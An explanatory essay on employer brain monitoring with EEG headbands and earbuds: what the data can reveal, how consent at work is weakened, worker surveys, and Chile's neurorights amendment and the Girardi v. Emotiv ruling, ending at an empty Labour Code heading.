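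A mining company that stores EEG recordings under its drivers' names could try to match them to recordings from an "anonymous" study of the same drivers, to identify whose data is whose. If the matches were correct, removing names from the study would protect the drivers much less than they might expect.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan also tested a defence that adjusts each recording to make its statistics more like everyone else's. It cut the best method's success from 90.8% to 9.9% but reduced accuracy at decoding the imagined movements by only 2.1 percentage points. They didn't test how it would affect a fatigue score.

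### Illness, age and emotion

Doctors routinely use EEG to diagnose epilepsy, and Stopczynski and colleagues say that around 20 electrodes are often enough for a basic diagnosis. A two-channel forehead band might detect some abnormal activity, but a normal reading would not rule out epilepsy.

Some research on psychiatric illness used even less equipment. Stopczynski and colleagues describe a study that compared 102 people with schizophrenia and 102 without it, using three electrodes for three minutes. Another study looked for signs of depression in eight minutes of recording from three electrodes, by comparing alpha waves on the two sides of the forehead, where a headband sits. However, a difference between the averages of two groups isn't enough to diagnose one employee. High accuracy figures in this field are also suspect because data leakage is common.

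Medical and consumer hardware already overlap. Sean Pauzauskie, a hospital neurologist and medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, noticed that anyone could buy the devices his epilepsy patients used, according to Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*. Outside a medical setting, the main US health privacy law did not protect the data these devices collected.

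Age and sex matter less because an employer normally has both on file. Brain rhythms change with age, so software can roughly estimate a worker's age from them. Muhaimin and Nagarajan cite work on hiding gender in EEG, which implies that EEG carries some trace of it, but they give no figure for how accurately software can detect it. Either trait could help someone narrow down whose recording is in an unnamed file.

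The evidence on emotion is weaker. Researchers typically show people film clips or pictures chosen to provoke a feeling, then train software to tell the responses apart. Anger at a supervisor may look quite different in brain data from a reaction to a sad film. Frowning also produces muscle signals at the forehead that software could mistake for brain activity. The Neurorights Foundation says wearables are beginning to decode emotions, but it campaigns for tighter rules.

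### Recognising a face or a number

EEG can also show when someone recognises something. About 300 milliseconds after a person notices an item that matters to them, the voltage at the scalp briefly rises, a response researchers call the P300. Stopczynski and colleagues describe an experiment that used the P300 to narrow down people's PINs, birth dates and acquaintances. The volunteers had to follow the procedure but didn't need to know its purpose. Another team flashed faces in a video for 13.3 milliseconds, too briefly for viewers to notice, and reported promising results in detecting whether a viewer knew the face.

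This method requires precise timing and control over what the wearer sees, so it would be very hard to use on someone driving a truck. An office worker wearing EEG earbuds at a company laptop would be an easier target. An employer trying to find the source of a leak could, in principle, flash journalists' names on the screen and look for a response. The employer would have to flash the names many times, because a single response is faint. No employer is known to have tried this.

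### Words and pictures

The language experiment closest to a workplace headband comes from a company called nubrain. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026) used 19 dry electrodes to record one person silently reading stories. For each word, the software ranked the candidates from a pool of 512 word presentations. On average, it put the right word in its top ten 6.7 percentage points more often than chance. This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose and scored their models on the same data. The reader also saw one word at a time, so the software had the exact time each word appeared.

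The best-known older result used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), in which a scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published a decoder that reconstructed stories three volunteers heard in the scanner. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the 2022 preprint, it got 92% to 94% of words wrong but often captured the gist. The researchers found that it needed the person's cooperation in both training and use, and that volunteers could disrupt it by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story.

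Meta's Brain2Qwerty software decodes what people type from their brain activity. Volunteers memorised short sentences and typed them while wearing an EEG cap or sitting in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, a helmet-like machine that detects the brain's magnetic fields (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*). The preprint *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) suggests that the software relies on the brain's control of movement, although higher-level thinking also contributes. It therefore mainly reveals what someone is typing, which an employer can learn far more cheaply by logging keystrokes.

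*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) tested whether typing rhythm could explain the result. When the researchers replaced the brain signals with artificial ones that kept the same timing structure, accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to chance. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version with ten times as much data per person. It got 39% of words wrong on average. The error rate for the best participant was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

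Implants can pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of four people who had lost most or all of their intelligible speech. Three of them imagined saying sentences on cue while a decoder wrote out the sentences.

| Study | Equipment | People | Recording per person | Result | What the person had to do |
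|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquardt and colleagues | 19 dry EEG electrodes | 1 | 49 hours | 6.7 points above chance | Read one word at a time |
| Tang and colleagues | fMRI scanner | 3 | 16 hours for training | 92–94% of words wrong | Lie still and listen |
| *Brain-to-Text Decoding* | 64-sensor EEG cap | 20 | About 1 hour | 67% of characters wrong | Type memorised sentences |
| Dolan | 306-sensor MEG scanner | 19 | About 1 hour | 29% of characters wrong | Type memorised sentences |
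| Zhang and colleagues | MEG scanner | 9 | 10 hours | 39% of words wrong | Type sentences |
| Kunz and colleagues, 50-word vocabulary | Implants | 3 | Up to 1 hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempts to speak | 14–33% of words wrong | Imagine saying sentences |
| Kunz and colleagues, 125,000-word vocabulary | Implants | 2 | As above | 26–54% of words wrong | Imagine saying sentences |

The character and word figures are not directly comparable, because one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. The second Brain2Qwerty's improvement over the first is therefore larger than it looks in the table.

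Other strong results from 2026 concern speech that people hear. In *Technical Report on RUNE*, Yang and Duan (2026) used MEG to rank candidate words, and the correct word was in the top ten 64% of the time on average. Writing out whole sentences is much harder. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cites an attempt that used ten hours of MEG data per person and still got 65.8% of characters wrong.

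Kunz and colleagues also tested whether software could decode thoughts that participants had not been told to put into words. When two people counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. When participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. A decoder trained only on attempts to speak also picked up some inner speech, so an implant could leak words its user never meant to share. To prevent this, the researchers built a lock that opens when the user silently says a keyword. In tests with one person, it responded correctly 98.75% of the time. A paralysed employee with such an implant would have good reason to insist that the employer could not turn the lock off.

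Image decoding is easy to overrate because an image generator can turn a vague guess into a sharp picture. Software that identified only the category "dog" could draw a convincing dog without detecting anything else about the one the person saw. Shukla and colleagues list an EEG dataset recorded with just eight electrodes, but its nine volunteers looked at pictures from only 20 categories. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes a more flexible system that writes sentences about scenes people see or imagine, but it needs an fMRI scanner.

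### Which limits could more data overcome?

A headband would fall short of these results partly because the skull distorts the electrical signals that EEG records much more than the magnetic fields that MEG records. On the same typing task, the Brain2Qwerty preprint reported 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. But MEG is hard to use at work because metal distorts the recording. The researchers had to replace an ordinary keyboard with one that had silver springs, and a haul truck contains far more metal than a keyboard.

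The position of the electrodes also matters. When Marquardt and colleagues removed four electrodes from the back and sides of the head, their software's advantage over chance at identifying words fell by about a third. A forehead band has no electrodes in those places, and a better model cannot recover signals the band doesn't record.

More data could help with other limits. Marquardt and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added recordings, as did Zhang and colleagues with MEG and *Cephalonauts One* (2026) with fMRI. The gains were roughly log-linear, so each similar improvement required doubling the data. Data from other people helps too. *Text Without Typing* reports that the second Brain2Qwerty had a median word error of 66.5% when researchers trained it on one person alone and 47.8% when they combined data from all nine.

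Private thought is harder to decode, because training a decoder requires a record of what the person was thinking at each moment, and nobody has one. Marquardt and colleagues cite an experiment with a five-word vocabulary in which software identified the word a person was silently reading 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The software did no better than chance on inner speech, even with MEG. Detecting when a word begins is also hard. In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026), detectors found only 61% of the beginnings of heard words and raised many false alarms.

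An employer could collect 49 hours of EEG from one person in just over six eight-hour shifts. Unlike a driver's recording, an office worker's might come with text to train on, because a company computer can log every keystroke and much of what appears on the screen. I know of no employer that has built a dataset pairing EEG with this text, but it would supply some of the labels that researchers now spend months collecting.

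### What happens to stored recordings?

A company can reanalyse stored EEG without having the worker wear the headband again. Researchers already reuse old recordings, such as the clinical EEG in REVE's training data. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked what companies might be able to read in five years from data they collect today. With data from a forehead band, they are more likely to detect signs of illness or identify the worker than to decode sentences. Stopczynski and colleagues call the disclosure of raw EEG irreversible, because people cannot replace their brains as they would a stolen password.

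Deleting the raw voltage recording does not fully solve this. Pernet and colleagues' panel rated the power spectrum, the strength of the signal at each frequency, more distinctive than the raw recording, giving it a 4 for singling people out. Fatigue software calculates much the same thing to produce its score. Stopczynski and colleagues propose keeping the recording under the wearer's control and releasing only the answer to a specific question. For a driver, that answer could be the fatigue level.

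Most companies have given themselves more freedom than that. In *Safeguarding Brain Data*, Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024) reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies for the Neurorights Foundation. They concluded that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits, though Magee and colleagues put the figure at "all thirty". Twenty companies said they could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances, nine were unclear and one ruled it out. Two implied that they sold data, four said they did not, and the other 24 did not mention it. Only 14 explicitly gave customers a right to delete their data.

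Seventeen companies mentioned removing identifying details, but none explained how difficult that is with neural data. Twelve warned that data could pass to a new owner in a merger or sale. Such sales happen in this industry; for example, Wenco bought SmartCap in 2021.

The review shows what companies' policies allow, which may be more than the companies actually do. Eight of the 30 companies had policies that covered only their websites, and the foundation counted unclear policies as allowing data sharing. The review covered consumer products, so an employer's contract could be stricter or looser.

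I found no later review that repeats the count. The market is now much larger than that sample, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has mapped 271 neurotechnology companies. In April 2025 several Democratic senators wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission, asking it to investigate whether companies were exploiting consumers' brain data. Truthout reports that the agency confirmed receiving the letter but would not comment further.

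## When is brain monitoring at work coercive?

Brain monitoring is coercive when a worker can't refuse it, or stop it later, without losing pay, work or standing. A truck driver whose employer chose the headset may have to accept the maker's data policy to keep the job, while a shopper who dislikes that policy can buy another headset or none at all.

Coercive monitoring isn't always wrong. Employers also require hard hats and alcohol tests, and most people accept both. But if workers had no real choice, their agreement can't justify the monitoring. The employer then needs another reason, such as preventing crashes, and evidence that the monitoring helps.

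Two imaginary workplaces show the range, and later sections apply each law to them.

- **The mine** requires its haul-truck drivers to wear an EEG headband throughout the shift. Supervisors see each driver's fatigue score. A driver who refuses the headband can't drive.
- **The office** offers its staff free earbuds that track attention. Nobody has to take them. Employees see their own scores, and managers receive only team averages.

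The mine's programme is plainly coercive. Whether the office's programme is coercive depends on how managers treat people who decline, and on whether an average hides individual scores. Suppose a team of five averages 62. Ana then stops wearing her earbuds, and the other four, whose scores haven't changed, average 70. Her manager can work out that Ana's score was 5 × 62 − 4 × 70 = 30.

### How workers lose the choice

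Workers can lose their jobs for refusing a condition of employment. Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission (2015), heard the case of an underground truck driver whose employer dismissed him after about six years. He had repeatedly refused to come to work clean-shaven for a respirator fitting. A mine that treats a brain-monitoring headband as safety equipment could similarly dismiss a worker who refuses to wear it.

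A programme can also be voluntary on paper but put workers who refuse at a disadvantage. *Neurosurveillance in the workplace* (Muhl and Andorno, 2023) describes a hypothetical luxury-goods company whose owner orders all 120 employees to wear EEG helmets. The workers split evenly in a union vote, so he makes the helmets optional and pays wearers 15% more. Two months later, he also gives wearers first choice of shifts and holidays, and better prospects of promotion.

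The owner could call the 15% bonus a reward, since nobody's pay has fallen. But someone who refuses now earns 13% less than a colleague doing the same job, and if the owner later freezes basic pay, the bonus will become part of the normal wage. Giving wearers first choice of shifts is more clearly a penalty, because good shifts are limited and everyone else is left with worse hours than before.

Refusal can also look suspicious. Employees who expect high scores have the most reason to volunteer. In Muhl and Andorno's story, some are keen to prove they work harder than their colleagues. Once they join, a manager may assume the others have something to hide. That gives the next most confident employee a reason to join too, even though nobody has made a threat.

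Well-paid professionals could face similar pressure. *Workplace Neurosurveillance* (Sosa Navarro, 2026) recounts a hypothetical from the legal scholar Allan McCay in which law firms charge clients for a "billable unit of attention" instead of for hours worked. If a lawyer spent eight hours on a case and her headset counted five as attentive, the client would pay for five. The firm might leave the headset optional, but a lawyer without one could not bill a client who insisted on measured attention. The firm also could not justify the headset as a way to prevent accidents. And the headset might fail to count a useful idea that came to the lawyer while her mind wandered.

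Covert collection of brain data doesn't put pressure on workers, because they don't know there is anything to refuse. Brain sensors are hard to hide from the person wearing them, so employers are more likely to leave the collection unexplained than to hide the sensor. For example, a driver may wear a sensor headband without knowing that the company keeps the recordings.

Employers can repurpose neural data that workers may have given willingly. Farahany told the World Economic Forum's *They're already here* (2016) that EEG caps sold to detect drowsiness could also track when people are most productive and whether they show signs of early dementia. Muhl and Andorno give the example of a driver with depression, who would not necessarily endanger passengers and might benefit from staying at work. An employer that found signs of the illness in fatigue data might remove the driver anyway.

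Bongers and Fisher (2016), in *Empowering Miners to Eliminate Fatigue*, report that spoken reassurance rarely calms workers who expect discipline, especially if the company has used an earlier monitoring tool to discipline people. The written promise that SmartCap's developer recommends is better, but its value depends on whether a driver can enforce it.

### Why consent is weak

A worker usually has more to lose than an employer when they disagree. If one of 200 drivers quits over the headband, the mine loses 0.5% of its drivers, while the driver loses their income. Workers with savings, rare skills or a strong union can refuse more easily. Contract workers may find it harder, and Bongers and Fisher say these workers more often feel pressure to give management favourable feedback about fatigue technology.

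European data protection authorities have concluded that employees are "almost never in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", according to *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024). Some developers are also cautious. *See the Emotion* (2026), which describes software that turns EEG into emoji-like faces, rules out its use wherever a power imbalance might make people feel forced to take part.

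Muhl and Andorno add two problems with consent that would remain even if workers were free to refuse. Consent should be informed, but brain signals may reveal things that workers don't know about themselves, such as a predisposition to a serious mental illness. Consent should also be specific to a particular use, so a driver who agrees to fatigue monitoring has not agreed to let the employer use the data to compare everyone's efficiency.

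Unequal power between employers and workers can weaken consent to brain monitoring. The same inequality affects agreements about wages and hours, yet few people conclude that every employment contract is invalid. The law doesn't rely on consent alone for those agreements, and many countries set minimum wages and safety standards that workers can't sign away. The practical question is whether the law should also stop employers from asking workers to waive some protections for brain data.

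Another remedy is to let workers decide together. The Queensland Government's *Coal Mining Safety and Health Regulation 2017* (2017) requires the senior manager of a coal mine that assesses workers for fatigue to agree the criteria with a majority of the workers there. For drug tests, the manager need only make a reasonable attempt to reach agreement, and if the majority disagrees, a recognised standard applies in the meantime. Under the regulation, a mine may use fitness records only to decide whether someone is fit for work, and must eventually destroy them after the person leaves. A mine could therefore use a fatigue score to stand a driver down, but not to set the driver's pay.

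The vote seems to have made a difference. According to Farahany's *This is the battle for your brain at work*, unionised workers at Rio Tinto's Hail Creek mine in Queensland refused to wear SmartCaps in 2015. Bongers's *Fatigue Monitoring in Queensland Coal* (2019) called the state's coal mines the "one glaring exception" to worldwide adoption of fatigue monitoring, and blamed the consent rule. Bongers was an executive of the company selling the headband, so he had reason to see the rule as an obstacle. Miners elsewhere might also have refused if they had been able to. Still, a ballot doesn't give each worker a choice, because if 51% of the drivers agree, the other 49% may have to wear the headband.

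### What workers say they would accept

Surveys suggest that many people would like information about their own brains but don't want their employer to have it. *Air Traffic Controllers' Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing* (Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 174 French air traffic controllers, trainees and instructors about brain, heart and eye measurements. Participants rated the acceptability of each proposed use of their data from 0 to 100. The median rating was 100 when only they would see their own data, 65 when it would be added to an anonymous pool used to improve their tools, and 0 when a colleague, manager or safety centre could see it.

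They particularly disliked the brain sensors, which had an average median rating of 6 across a headband, a helmet and a medical cap. Some objections were practical, such as whether the device would fit with their headphones. Most (72%) expected physiological monitoring to worsen their well-being at work, and one person expected an improvement. Yet 78% would accept the measurements in a temporary study. The 18 working controllers who had already used such sensors at work were more favourable than the others, either because experience reassured them or because those who tried the sensors were more willing to begin with.

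*Understanding the Ethical Concerns for Neurotechnology in the Future of Work* (Martinez, Benerradi and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 92 workers in several countries. About 61% were interested in tracking their own mental activity, and the same share were uncomfortable with workload monitoring in the workplace. 45% said they would not let their employer do it, 21% said they would, and the rest were unsure. About half thought brain scanning would raise their productivity, but two-thirds thought it would damage trust between them and their employer.

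The answers changed a lot with the recipient and the purpose:

| Sharing mental workload data with | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| An employer, to improve working conditions | 64% | 17% |
| An employer, to assess how hard tasks are | 54% | 26% |
| Family and friends | 49% | 26% |
| Outside parties such as insurers | 13% | 63% |

A company can get more workers to accept brain-monitoring earbuds by describing them as a way to earn more breaks. That description may be honest, but the workers would be approving the promised use, and their answers would be weak evidence of what they would think if the company later used the data to decide promotions.

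*Wearable Biosensors in the Workplace* (2022) reports the most favourable results, based on 344 responses from employers and employees in British Columbia. Only 28% said they would not share brain data anonymously for purposes such as research or safety policy. But 72% said employees own the data from workplace sensors, and 82% opposed passing it to a new employer. More than three-quarters thought it extremely important for employers to explain how they would use the data and who would see it.

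Farahany's laboratory asked 110 Americans whose access to their brain data would worry them most. Employers came first, well ahead of governments, insurers and hackers.

None of these samples represents workers in general. More than half of Martinez and colleagues' respondents were 25 or younger, and 99% of the Canadian respondents said their workplace didn't use brain sensors, so they were mostly imagining being monitored. Workers who wear a headband may get used to it, or may dislike it more once a supervisor calls about a score. None of these studies randomly assigned workers to compulsory, optional or private monitoring, which would have provided better evidence.

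### Can an employer justify it anyway?

The best argument for compulsion is that a tired driver who falls asleep in a haul truck can kill other people, who never agreed to the risk. Courts and tribunals already give safety considerable weight. *Safety more important than privacy in high risk industries* (2015), an article from the Australian law firm Cooper Grace Ward, describes a ruling in favour of a coal terminal that wanted to introduce random drug tests despite a union's objections. Employers can also be liable for failing to manage fatigue. In 2016 a Queensland court held a mine operator, a contractor and a labour-hire company liable for A$1.2 million over one worker's serious injuries, according to Mondaq's *Fatigue management failings lead to $1.2 million judgment against multiple parties*.

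Unlike a drug test, a headband records continuously, and software can later search the recording for something else. Fatigue develops during a shift, so a test at the gate would miss it. That is a good reason to monitor during the shift if the monitoring works, but there is little evidence that headbands prevent accidents, and many alarms may be false. The need to detect fatigue is also a much better reason for an alarm in the cab than for storing six months of scores under the driver's name.

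Farahany accepts fatigue monitoring within limits. She argues more broadly for cognitive liberty, a right to control one's own brain and mental experiences. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2023), she says this right should include access to information about one's own brain and the freedom to decide whether to enhance or change it. That is why she doesn't want to ban the devices. An employee might find earbuds useful for managing her own time. In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, she says that mental privacy should be the default at work and that an employer should get access only for a legitimate interest, such as tracking fatigue. According to an abstract of her article *Neurotech at Work* (2023), she also calls for clear policies, openness about how employers use the data, employee consent and secure storage.

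Much depends on who decides which interests are legitimate. Farahany writes that existing privacy laws often let employers cite efficiency and productivity as reasons for monitoring, which could justify the office's earbuds as easily as the mine's headbands. Consent won't solve this if workers can't realistically refuse. Futurism makes a more fundamental objection, that she offers a false choice between good and bad uses by employers when workplaces could also do without the technology. Her best reply is that a ban would also stop a driver who wants a warning from getting one, though the driver could get that warning without the score being sent to a supervisor.

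Muhl and Andorno would judge monitoring by its purpose. They think employers can reasonably want to monitor concentration in dangerous jobs, such as driving high-speed trains, but they would prohibit the use of data on cognitive abilities for hiring, promotion or dismissal. They would also stop employers from using brain data to look for early signs of neurological disease. That last rule has a drawback, because a worker with undiagnosed epilepsy might want to know. In the Canadian survey, 69% said a workplace should definitely tell a worker if a sensor detected a possible medical condition. One compromise would be to send such a finding to the worker or an independent doctor and keep it from the manager.

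OnLabor's *Neuro-surveillance and the right to be humans at work* takes a stricter view, calling for a ban on workplace brain data except in indispensable cases and citing the US law that restricts lie-detector tests. This would rule out the office's earbuds. The mine could use headbands only if it showed that cameras, reaction tests and better rosters weren't enough. Employers could object that no single safety measure is indispensable when several overlap, and that a second warning might still save a life. But they would need evidence that the headband catches dangerous episodes the other measures miss.

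Unions put more emphasis on bargaining power. Muhl and Andorno summarise a 2023 guide from UNI Global Union, a federation with affiliates in 150 countries. The federation asks for notice and trial periods before new technology is introduced, and for workers to be able to understand and appeal an algorithm's results. It opposes using monitoring for individual productivity targets, or for discipline except after severe misconduct. The European Trade Union Confederation goes further in its *Blueprint to deliver quality jobs*, calling for mandatory union involvement in decisions to deploy AI and a ban on processing "non-work-related personal or psychological data". Managers would surely say that fatigue at the mine and attention at the office are related to work, so the ban might not cover either programme. Union involvement could fill some of that gap, but it would help less in workplaces without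 a union.

Some critics doubt that workers need special brain rights at all, because privacy law already limits what employers may do. Muhl and Andorno's own analysis offers support for this view, although Andorno helped to propose a right to mental privacy in 2017. They apply a test from *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about an employer that read an employee's Yahoo messages and then dismissed him. The court asked whether the employer had:

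- told employees about the monitoring in advance
- limited how far it intruded
- given legitimate reasons for it
- considered less intrusive methods
- used the results for the stated purpose, with regard to the consequences for the employee
- provided adequate safeguards

Muhl and Andorno conclude that the luxury-goods company would probably lose, since it could assess performance through ordinary reviews and feedback. The same reasoning would count against the office if managers used the earbuds to judge performance. The mine has a better reason for monitoring, so its case would depend on whether other methods could protect people equally well and on how supervisors used the scores.

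The test is sensible, and it doesn't depend on whether the data came from a brain or an inbox. But the court has not yet applied it to brain monitoring, and a driver deciding whether to refuse can't easily predict the result. Protection also varies by country. Farahany writes that in Mexico and South Korea an employee's consent generally satisfies the privacy rules, so accepting a job with a fully disclosed monitoring policy can count as consent. Sosa Navarro points to gaps in Convention 108+, an updated European data protection treaty. The treaty gives no special protection to emotions and thoughts unrelated to health, sexuality, politics or religion, and it doesn't cover fully anonymised data. The office might argue that its team averages are anonymous, though Ana's score shows why that could be wrong.

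### Five questions for any rule

A law can contain strong language about mental privacy and still leave the driver with no way to refuse. These questions test what it would change at the mine and the office:

1. **Does it cover workers?** A consumer law may protect someone who buys a headband but not someone whose employer issues one.
2. **Does it cover this data?** The law might protect the EEG recording but not the fatigue score, or a named person's score but not a team average.
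3. **Can the employer make consent a condition of the job?** If it can, the mine may simply ask for a signature. A ban on dismissing people who refuse would help, but an employer could still penalise them through bonuses, shifts or promotion.
4. **What does the safety exception allow?** It might permit only an alarm and a rest break, or it might also let supervisors store scores and use them for discipline.
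5. **Who can enforce it?** A driver or union may be able to go to court, or only a public authority may be able to act. If only the authority can, a driver who loses work for refusing has to wait for it to take up the case.

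## What does Chile's protection of brain activity give a worker?

Chile's constitution requires legislators to protect brain activity, but it doesn't explicitly give employees the right to refuse an EEG headband. Legislators don't appear to have passed the detailed law it requires yet, and the Supreme Court's landmark ruling on brain data concerned a man who had bought his own headset. A truck driver who objected to wearing a headband today would rely mostly on general privacy and labour law.

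### The 2021 amendment

In October 2021 Chile added a paragraph to the part of its constitution that guarantees life and physical and mental integrity. The paragraph, introduced by *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. It also requires ordinary legislation to set the conditions for using technology on people and to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it".

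That last phrase could cover a fatigue score as well as the voltages used to calculate it. But the paragraph doesn't define its terms or mention employers, consent or penalties, so a driver could not tell from it whether the mine's headband is lawful.

Five senators from the left and right sponsored the amendment, including Guido Girardi, a doctor. Much of the thinking behind it came from the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who later co-wrote the Neurorights Foundation's review of 30 companies. In *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”*, Pino Pino (2025) credits Yuste with laying the foundations for neurorights and linking them to Chilean regulation.

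Congress has been considering a separate bill on neurorights, mental integrity and neurotechnology research since 2020. *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología* (Reche Tello, 2021) outlines a draft with definitions, prohibitions and limits on consent. The limits on consent could help employees most, because they might protect a driver even if he had signed a consent form. The bill was still pending after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling and does not appear to have become law since.

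The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul followed Chile by adding neurorights to its constitution in 2023. Legislators have also proposed national laws in Argentina and Colombia. Argentina's proposal is the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (2025). The *Informe de ponencia para primer debate en Senado* covers Colombia's proposal, Senate bill 395 of 2025.

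### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi became the first person to test the amendment in court. He ordered an Insight, a wireless EEG headband, from the website of Emotiv, which also markets brain-sensing earbuds for offices. It arrived in March 2022. To use it, he created an account on Emotiv's cloud service and then installed its software, accepting the company's terms both times.

Girardi chose Emotiv's free licence, which did not let him export his brain recordings. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, and he would have had to pay to download a copy.

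He brought a *recurso de protección*, a constitutional action that lets people go directly to a court of appeals when someone violates or threatens certain basic rights. His lawyers argued that the stored recordings exposed him to hacking, re-identification, commercial use and surveillance. They also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a user closed an account. They asked the court to order Emotiv to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so.

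Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented, could withdraw that consent at any time and had never asked the company to delete anything. It called the risks hypothetical. It also said that the research data was anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's data protection law did not cover.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the action in May 2023. As Pino Pino explains, the judges treated the dispute largely as a matter of contract. Girardi had agreed to the terms at each stage, and he had described dangers that any technology platform might pose but had not shown that he faced a specific one. The court still ordered Emotiv to erase his data within 15 days, because the company was willing to do so.

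The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It called the amendment a direct mandate to protect people but relied more on two other arguments.

A Chilean law on scientific research with human subjects requires prior, express, free and informed consent. The court held that Emotiv could not avoid this requirement by anonymizing the data, and that a customer does not tacitly agree to research by buying a device. Emotiv needed separate consent that specified the purpose of the research.

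The other argument was that before a company sells a technology that records something as private as brain activity, the authorities should examine it. The Public Health Institute had already told the lower court that the Insight needed no health authorisation, but the customs service said the device required an import certificate and that it had found none. The Supreme Court concluded that selling the Insight without all the relevant authorisations, and without an evaluation by the health authority, violated the rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy.

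The court ordered the health institute and the customs service to assess the device, and ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the device. The court did not order Emotiv to change its privacy policy or suspend sales. It set no deadline for the two assessments, and Pino Pino's commentary, published in January 2025, reports no result from either.

### What could an employee use from the ruling?

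The court did not consider what happens when someone has no real choice about wearing a sensor. Girardi was free not to use the Insight. A driver who must wear a headband to keep their job has a stronger complaint, but the employer can also argue that the monitoring is for safety, an argument Emotiv never needed. Chilean judgments bind only the parties to the case, so another court could decide a similar case differently.

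The part of the ruling on research is the most useful to workers. The research law that the court applied lets people withdraw consent at any time without penalty or loss of benefits. If the company that makes the mine's headbands wanted to use drivers' recordings in a scientific study of sleep disorders, a driver's agreement to fatigue monitoring would not cover the study, on the court's reasoning. The mine also could not cut a driver's bonus for leaving the study. It is less clear whether improving a commercial fatigue algorithm counts as scientific research, and the rule doesn't help a driver who objects to the monitoring itself.

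Pino Pino argues that this was really a data protection case, because the Supreme Court mentioned the new paragraph without interpreting it. He adds that the judges relaxed the usual requirement to show a specific harm or threat, ordered a review that the health authority had already partly carried out, and ordered a deletion that Emotiv had already offered. Garcés Ramírez also reports in *Protección de datos neuronales* that the ruling's innovations and omissions have drawn criticism and raised doubts.

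The complaint about interpretation is the most serious for workers, because the ruling gives a judge hearing a driver's case no test for deciding when brain monitoring goes too far. The complaint about specific harm matters less, because a driver who has to wear a headband every shift, and whose supervisor sees the scores, can point to something that is already happening.

### Did Chile need the amendment?

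Chile's constitution already protected mental integrity and private life before 2021, and it has expressly protected personal data since 2018. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák question whether a further constitutional protection was necessary. The Girardi ruling partly supports their doubts, because the rights the court found Emotiv had violated were older than the amendment, and so was the research law. The judges could probably have reached the same result without the amendment.

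The amendment's sponsors argued that no existing text addressed how science and technology could affect a person's physical and mental integrity. A constitutional instruction can push legislators to fill such a gap and encourage judges to take an unfamiliar risk seriously. The amendment may have influenced the judges in Girardi's case, since the Supreme Court began its reasoning with it. It has had less effect on legislators, who have had five years to write the detailed rules.

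The focus on the brain also leaves a way around the protection. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer that receives a score labelling a job applicant emotionally unstable. A rule about neural data may apply if the score comes from a brain sensor, but may not apply if software produces the same score from the applicant's writing, even though the applicant could be rejected either way.

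### A data protection law that keeps moving

Chile's new general data protection law, Law 21.719, would strengthen a worker's position, but Congress has delayed it. The law appeared in the official gazette in December 2024 (Diario Oficial, *Ley Núm. 21.719*, 2024) and creates an agency to enforce the rules. As late as September 2026, the Diario Oficial (2026) gave the law's starting date as 1 December 2026.

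In November Congress approved postponing the new data protection law to 15 October 2027, partly because the agency was not yet running, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). On 19 November El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the postponement as ready to become law. If the government published it before 1 December, the 1999 privacy law still governs what employers do with brain data. An earlier version of the postponement bill left the new law's substantive duties unchanged, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

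Under the older law, passed in 1999, an organisation generally needs either permission in another law, such as labour law, or the person's informed written consent to process personal data, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Chile*. Narrow exceptions include one for some purely internal processing. The mine could therefore ask each driver to sign a consent form. The law has no specific rule for a driver who signs only to keep the job.

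The new law is better on that point because it presumes that consent is not freely given when an organisation collects data under a contract that doesn't need that data. An employer would struggle to justify a contract clause requiring office staff to wear attention-tracking earbuds, because people can do office work without them.

The new law gives extra protection to sensitive data, which includes health and biometric data, but it doesn't name neural data. A recording that reveals epilepsy would presumably count as health data. A score showing that someone is sleepy is harder to classify. Even for sensitive data, the law makes an exception when an employer needs the information to meet its obligations under labour law, and the mine would probably rely on it.

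### What the Labour Code adds

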